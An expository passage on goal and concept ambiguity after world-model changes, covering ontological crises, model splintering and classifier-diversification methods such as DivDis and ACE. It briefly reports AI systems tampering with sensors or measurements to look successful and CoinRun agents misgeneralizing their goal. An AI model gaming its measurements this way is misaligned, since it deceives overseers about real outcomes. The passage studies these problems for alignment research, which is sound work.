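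Machine-only synonyms cause a different problem from missing names when a system asks people to choose a meaning from a list. The candidate is on the list, in ordinary English, and works when a model reads it, but someone who wants one-sentence answers would probably skip over "lack". Testing the word on models can't reveal this problem, so the researchers would have to ask people what kind of answer they expect the word to produce.

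### New words for concepts that are hard to describe

A new word needs examples but no definition, so in principle it could stand for a concept nobody can describe. The evidence so far comes mostly from concepts people could already describe. To get the training answers for all seven concepts, the researchers told a language model in English what to write. They did the same for five more complex concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models, such as vocabulary related to islands and to payments. For four of the five, the new word worked about as well as the original description or better.

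Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept that was harder to describe, namely answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This definition is exact, but it gives a writer no guidance on what to put in the answer. The researchers therefore sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those that qualified. They trained this "likely" word together with new words for short answers and for answers with more numbers.

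When Gemma received the "likely" word, 66.7% of its answers met the condition, compared with 28.1% when it received five examples in the prompt instead. But the word may partly stand for a simpler concept, shortness. Of the answers to the "likely" word, 62.8% were short, and the new word for short answers produced likely answers 72.2% of the time, more often than the "likely" word itself.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that the word doesn't just make answers shorter, because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for a likely answer with more numbers. In that test, 24.4% of answers met the likelihood condition, compared with 10.2% when they asked only for more numbers, so the word seems to add something besides brevity. But the share of answers with more numbers also fell, from 96.9% to 76.7%, and leaving out numbers might itself make an answer more likely. This is encouraging evidence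 for a concept that is hard to describe, but it comes from a single example, and people don't use that concept.

A capable model may not need a new embedding to learn a concept from examples. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well on the simple concepts, but Gemma 3 4B did much worse than it had with the trained words.

Being able to refer to a concept is also different from understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier argument for new words. They still saw an advantage in an unfamiliar name, which would remind people that the concept may not match a human one. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", people will tend to assume that it matches the human concept of sentiment.

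A new word also doesn't settle which concept the examples represent. A word trained on the labeller's original two heaps would be as ambiguous as the heaps. If she labelled enough other objects, the sorting machine could learn her concept without a word for it. The word would be useful afterwards for giving instructions that mention the concept, such as to keep everything it applies to unless the fur is torn.

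## When a changed world model leaves the intended concept without a name

An agent can still have a goal after replacing the world model used to define it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined the goal using classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent later switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things its model no longer contains.

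De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and this situation an ontological crisis. The agent can't make plans until it has translated its goal into the new model. To ask its programmers which translation they meant, it first needs a list of candidates, and the right one may have no name in the vocabulary they used to write the goal.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since a new model doesn't change which readings are possible. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what happens in the world, and an agent could manipulate its readings instead of changing the world. Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has to reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, and lowers the readings by interfering with the sensors.

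### Translating a goal without names

De Blanc instead matches the states of the new model to the states of the old one. He uses simple models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one has 1. Both have the same actions and possible readings.

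The translation φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.7. De Blanc also defines a translation in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. A good pair of translations allows either model to do the other's work:

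$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1$$

The expression on the left starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of action x there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The expression on the right requires the two models to predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds the same two conditions with the models swapped, then has a program search for the translations that come closest to satisfying all four.

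None of this uses names, because de Blanc explicitly requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states.

He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's old model, the corridor has four locations in a row. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

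The best translation from ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth locations to the old second and third. It split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other location 0, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do.

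He also mentions an answer he finds slightly less plausible, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place. In the new one, the right end is the fifth location, and three steps from the left end is the fourth. A programmer who wanted the agent near a socket three steps from the left wall would have written the same goal as one who wanted it at the far end.

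Suppose the programmer had instead assigned a value of 1 to the old third location. The same translation would give the fourth location in the new model a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5. The agent would then stand next to the right end, even if the programmer had wanted it two steps from the left end. The method always produces an answer, but its only information about the programmer's intention is the values assigned to the old states.

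De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc, notes that it takes too much computation for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change. His example is also unusually easy because the agent can recognise both ends of the corridor by sight. An agent moving from atoms to quantum states would have far less to help it match its old model to its new one.

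Franklin and colleagues describe a real case of an ambiguity like the one in the corridor. During training in the video game CoinRun, agents got a reward for reaching a coin that was always on the right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

### When the features of death came apart

Changes outside fundamental physics can also break a concept. Franklin and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, use the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and when the heart stopped, the person also became permanently unresponsive and the brain began to decay. Once surgeons could stop and restart a heart, these features no longer went together. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant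 surgeons for causing many deaths.

This is an example of model splintering. According to Franklin and colleagues, nearly all human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when those features separate. Their proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a value, they call this value extrapolation.

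People extended the concept of death and introduced a new term. "Brain death" is now the usual definition, while "clinical death" corresponds to the old one. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if doctors ever learn to reconstruct brains.

A text-anchored proposer with only the older vocabulary could have written "the brain has permanently stopped working", so lacking the term "brain death" would have been a small obstacle. While all the features still occurred together, it would have been harder to recognize that this phrase and "the heart has stopped" were different candidates.

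"Preserving as much of its meaning as possible" also doesn't specify which parts of the meaning matter most. Both "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has permanently stopped working" preserve part of what people meant by death. To choose between them, someone has to know why people cared about the concept, or make a new decision about it.

### Two successors to Newton's mass

The theory of relativity splits a concept in a way that can be calculated exactly. In Newton's physics, an object's mass does not depend on its speed, and its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass, m, stays the same at every speed. Relativistic mass is the quantity that gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, and it equals

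$$\gamma m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Mass is the same at every speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |

At everyday speeds, γ is approximately 1 + v²/2c². At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, the two masses differ by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, or about five billionths of a gram for a one-tonne car. Every measurement Newton's contemporaries could make fitted both quantities equally well. But at 0.6 of the speed of light, γ is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25, so the relativistic mass is 25% larger.

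Suppose engineers who knew only Newton's physics built a gate that stops any object with a mass over 1.1 kilograms. An object with a rest mass of one kilogram arrives at 0.6 times the speed of light. If "mass" means rest mass, the gate should let it through. If it means relativistic mass, the object has a mass of 1.25 kilograms and the gate should stop it.

The engineers have no separate name for either quantity, but they can describe both. "The mass it has when standing still" describes rest mass, and "its momentum divided by its velocity" describes relativistic mass. A proposer could have written both phrases using only Newton's terms, but nobody had a reason to list them as alternatives because they were supposed to describe the same thing. The quantum version of the temperature example may be harder, since even a long description in the old vocabulary might not specify the right states.

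The philosopher Hartry Field discussed mass in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the word "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, without determinately referring to either. The table shows why this view is tempting, since whichever quantity we choose makes one of two central Newtonian claims true and the other false.

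Field returns to the example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* and points out that Newton had revealed a similar split in an older concept. "Heavier than" could mean having more mass or having more weight. A five-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a one-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs less. People who had only compared rocks in the same place had no need to choose between the two meanings. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, in which case our own terms are indeterminate in ways we can't yet detect.

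One objection to this account is that relativity favours rest mass, which has the same value for every observer and belongs to the object rather than to its motion. On this view, "mass" always referred to rest mass, and Newton was wrong about momentum at high speeds. This is a good reason to use the word for rest mass now, but it is weaker evidence of what earlier speakers meant, since in their theory mass was both the same for every observer and equal to momentum divided by velocity. An opposite objection is that the reference of terms such as "mass" is unstable, which *Meaning spaces* says Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* states clearly. If the reference changed completely, the engineers meant neither quantity.

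Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, defends a theorem that limits how much these disagreements matter. If an old theory and its replacement both succeed in some domain, then under natural conditions the terms behind the old theory's success correspond to terms in the new theory within that domain. Classical and relativistic mass are one of his examples. This correspondence explains why the gate can keep sorting slow objects after the theory changes. It doesn't settle how the gate should sort fast ones, because it holds only where the old theory worked.

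The philosopher Steve Leeds accepts that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate, but denies that it makes sense to say this of terms in our own. Field suggests that Leeds relies on the idea that reference is nearly trivial for a speaker's own words, so that "mass" simply refers to mass. Even if this is correct, it doesn't help an engineer programming the gate today, because "'mass' refers to mass" doesn't determine what a later machine should do if physicists split the concept again.

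The example also challenges Franklin and colleagues' statement that only concepts with a mathematical formalisation are safe from splintering. Newton's concept of mass appears in exact equations, yet it splintered. They could reply that the equations never defined mass purely mathematically, since they also describe the physical world, but that would mean hardly any goal that concerns the world is safe from splintering.

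### Intentions without a name and intentions that nothing settles

Even if Field is right about the word "mass", a particular person may have meant something more definite. An engineer who has never heard of relativity might set the limit of 1.1 kilograms to protect a wall behind the gate from objects with too much momentum. Relativistic mass suits her purpose better than rest mass. If someone explained the new physics to her, she could say that the fast object is the kind of thing she wanted to stop. The new model contains a successor to the concept she intended, although she had no name for it.

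Now suppose an engineer copied the limit from an old form, and neither he nor the people who wrote the form had a purpose that distinguishes the two quantities. If someone asked him to choose, he might still answer, but his answer would be a new decision, because there is no earlier fact about which quantity he meant.

A longer list of candidates helps the engineer with the wall, because a short one might omit "momentum divided by velocity". It doesn't help the engineer with the form, because even if his list clearly named every quantity in physics, nothing about his intention would favour one over another.

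The factory labeller is like the engineer with the wall, since she can judge new objects reliably without a word for the quality she goes by. The programmer in de Blanc's corridor could be like either engineer. The goal has a correct translation if there was a socket three steps from the left wall, but it may not have one if the programmer only ever thought of "that square at the end".

Whether a concept applies can also be settled in some new cases and unsettled in others. Almost everyone, even with only the old definition, would agree that a heart-transplant patient who goes home did not die on the operating table. The case is harder when a patient's brain has permanently stopped working but a machine keeps the heart beating. Families and doctors may sincerely disagree about whether that patient is dead, and the old usage may not have settled the question for anyone.

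This suggests treating a verdict as settled if every acceptable successor leads to it. For a one-kilogram object moving at 30 metres per second, the gate should open whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. Only an object for which the two lead to different verdicts needs a further decision. But the rule depends on listing every acceptable successor, because a missing one might have led to a different verdict.

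### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

If the right successor may have no name, one option is to generate candidates without using words. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced an early method for this, DivDis, which trains several classifiers that give the same answers on the old, labelled examples but different answers on new, unlabelled ones. Each classifier is a candidate meaning for the labels.

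Their running example is similar to the one with wolves on snow and foxes on grass. Every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background would therefore disagree only about new photographs, such as one of a cow in the desert.

The classifiers in DivDis are "heads", small final sections attached to a shared network that extracts features from the image. On the labelled photographs, ordinary training makes every head predict the right label. On the unlabelled ones, a further term in the training objective reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

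$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of photographs for which one head outputs a and the other outputs b. Suppose cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand each make up a quarter of the new photographs. Then every p(a,b) for the animal head and the background head is 1/4, and p(a) and p(b) are 1/2. The mutual information is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, so training favours this pair.

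Lee and colleagues could have rewarded disagreement directly, but a head could then get a perfect score by relying on the same feature as another head and always giving the opposite answer on the new photographs. Mutual information is high for such a pair, because each head's answer determines the other's.

They tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every water bird in the labelled set had water behind it and every land bird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the better of its two heads was right 82.4% of the time. Two ordinary networks trained separately reached 34.8%, because both tended to learn the easier feature. DivDis did worse on a collection of celebrity photographs with a weaker link between the label and the misleading feature. It scored 55.0% on the hardest group, while an existing method that had more information for tuning reached 81.1%.

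A related method, D-BAT, rewards models for disagreeing directly. It trains them one after another, so that each new model disagrees with the previous ones on the new examples. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes the method's aim as spreading the models across the whole space of solutions that fit the old data.

Both methods depend on how often the intended concept and its rivals differ. If only 10% of the new photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, in equal numbers, the animal head and the background head have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. An artificial pair of heads that disagree on half the photographs would score better under DivDis, and a pair that disagree on all of them would score better under D-BAT.

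*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with ACE, a method that requires only a minimum amount of disagreement. Suppose there are 1,000 new photographs and the minimum is 10%. ACE finds the 50 photographs that the first head is most likely to classify as "cow" and the second as "camel", and the 50 that they are most likely to classify the other way round. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently about those 100, updating the two groups as training proceeds. The heads are free to agree on the other 900.

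One test used the original version of the bird photographs, in which a few labelled examples break the link between bird and background. The researchers gave the heads labels only for the birds. ACE's heads reached 92.8% accuracy on birds and 90.7% on backgrounds, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis. Accuracy on backgrounds matters if a person will choose a concept from a list, because the choice is harder to understand when a head has learned the rival concept imprecisely.

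Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a benchmark for detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements of what it did. "The outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" agree on trusted examples but differ when the system tampers. The method designed for this task outperformed ACE on both datasets, though ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one of them. Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, partly funded the research, and a patent on ACE is pending, so an independent replication would be useful.

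ACE works poorly if the minimum rate of disagreement is set higher than the true rate. The researchers suggest trying several values and watching for a jump in error on held-out data, but they chose their rule for picking the value using information that a real user wouldn't have. Heads can also disagree because of features unrelated to the intended concept.

Other successors change different parts of the design. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of new examples. This is useful when nobody has seen what the changed world will look like, but researchers then can't check in advance that the models disagree about the cases that matter. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that a model that perfectly optimises some earlier training objectives for disagreement may still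 not disagree as much as possible. The paper proposes a replacement objective and suggests that it could give methods like D-BAT a sounder mathematical basis.

### How many candidates are enough?

Classifiers do not need names, but they don't cover every concept either. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that a flexible network can fit the old labels and still classify the new cases in any way. The number of possible classifications doubles with every new case, as with the ways of splitting 200 images into two heaps.

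They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Take four new photographs, all of cows. Here are seven candidate classifications, with 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel":

$$0000,\;\; 1100,\;\; 0011,\;\; 1010,\;\; 0101,\;\; 1001,\;\; 0110$$

No two of the seven candidates agree on more than half the photographs, so the set is very diverse. But the correct answer is 1111, and no candidate gets more than two photographs right. Benoit and colleagues show that sets like this, with 2n − 1 candidates for n new photographs, can exist for much larger collections.

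Their experiments are consistent with this. When they increased the number of D-BAT's models from two to five on the bird photographs with a perfect link between bird and background, the best model's accuracy on the hardest group stayed at 57.1%. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and did worse in another test with as many as 64 heads. These are the accuracies if someone always picks the best candidate.

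The choice of network made much more difference. In these experiments, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best network also depended on the unlabelled examples. In one test of D-BAT, a simple network reached 89.2% and a more elaborate one 56.7%. With different unlabelled examples and nothing else changed, the simple network scored 55.4% and the elaborate one 77.0%.

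DivDis and its successors are therefore limited by what a network learns easily, rather than by a vocabulary. They have a good chance of finding an unnamed concept that is easy for the network to learn, but they may miss one that is hard to learn, however many heads the network has. Like VisDiff's benchmark, the published tests of these methods use only concepts that have names.

### Inventing predicates when predictions fail

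Classifiers sort cases that arrive in a fixed form, such as images, but an agent whose world model is wrong may need new building blocks for that model. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds them whenever its predictions fail.

The agent's model consists of logical rules about what each action changes. These rules use predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is next to". If something happens that no rule predicted, the agent looks for a new rule to explain it. It removes any rule that predicted something that didn't happen.

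To find new rules, it fills in templates. One of them is

$$P(X,Y) \leftarrow Q(X,Z),\; R(Z,Y),$$

which states that X has relation P to Y if X has relation Q to some Z, and Z has relation R to Y. If Q and R are both "is a parent of", P is "is a grandparent of". The agent could build this relation even if no language had a word for it. When a rule needs a part that the model lacks, the agent uses a template to define the part from simpler ones, gives it a label such as p2, and keeps it for later rules.

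Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. By step 23, the agent's model had 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. The researchers interpret two of these predicates, p2 and p5, as "moving" and "moving into lava". The agent used p2 in its rules for both movement and death. It reached the goal on its second attempt, while a standard neural-network agent first reached it on its 129th. The same rules worked on a larger grid.

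The labels p2 and p5 carry no meaning, so this method doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary the way captions do. But people supplied the basic predicates, their types and the templates, and every invented predicate is a combination of those. DreamCoder's saved functions have the same limitation. The grid world is also fully visible and contains no randomness. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues hope that future versions will learn the basic predicates too. An agent would need to do this to move from atoms to something that isn't made of atoms.

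The agent also invents predicates to predict what will happen, which is a different task from working out what someone wanted. If its predictions about fast objects failed, a more powerful version might invent quantities corresponding to rest mass and relativistic mass. It could then predict perfectly how the one-kilogram object moves, but would still have no basis for deciding whether the gate should stop it.

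### Choosing a candidate by judging examples

A person can choose among candidate concepts that have no names by judging cases on which the candidates disagree. This is the reverse of the grandmaster study, in which people tried to learn a machine's concept from examples. After DivDis trains its heads, it asks a person to label the new photographs on which they disagree most, then keeps the head that matches the most labels. For the cows and camels, a single photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough.

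Choosing the photographs carefully greatly reduces the number that need labels. If two candidates differ on 10% of new cases, there is a 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% chance that 16 randomly chosen cases will include none on which they differ. With well-chosen cases, each answer can rule out up to half the candidates, so six answers could be enough to pick one of 64. Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough in a test with two heads. In other tests, DivDis did better with four labels from the new data than two competing methods did with 128.

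They also suggest choosing a head without new labels, by highlighting the parts of an old image that each head relies on. In their example, each image has a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a vehicle. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew that the label referred to vehicles could choose immediately. This works less well when the heads rely on the same part of the image. Highlighting an egg doesn't show whether a head is using the egg's colour, its shape or some weighting of the two.

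Benoit and colleagues point out that with DivDis, judging examples can't recover a concept that isn't among the candidates. One of the wrong candidates will still score highest, but a low score can be a warning. A head that matches only 10 of 16 labels probably hasn't learned the concept the person had in mind.

But the score may also look perfect when all the heads make the same mistake, because in DivDis the person is asked only about cases where the heads disagree. Adding some random cases on which they agree would help. If the person disagrees with all the heads on 5% of those cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake.

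The person also has to be able to judge the disputed cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity when behaviour in training can't distinguish two goals. More labels don't resolve the ambiguity if they come only from cases where the two goals agree. If the person judges outcomes by what the cameras show, "the outcome is good" and "the outcome looks good on camera" will always receive the same label. To tell them apart, she would need another way to check what happened.

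When nothing settles which successor someone meant, labels can be misleading. The engineer who copied the limit from a form might say "stop it" when he sees the fast object. A system would record this as evidence that he meant relativistic mass, and might then confidently apply that concept to thousands of other cases. The formal setup used by Daniels and colleagues cannot represent his situation, because it assumes a human concept that labels every possible input.

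Letting people answer "I can't say" would be a simple improvement. Researchers could also ask about the same case again a week later, or describe it differently. If the answers change, the intention may be unsettled, or the case may be hard to judge. Consistent answers are better evidence of a definite intention, but they aren't proof, because someone may remember an arbitrary choice and repeat it.

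Daniels and colleagues also suggest keeping the whole set of candidate classifiers, instead of choosing one, to get a better estimate of uncertainty. The gate could then open or close automatically whenever rest mass and relativistic mass give the same answer, and hold any other object until someone decides what the limit is for.
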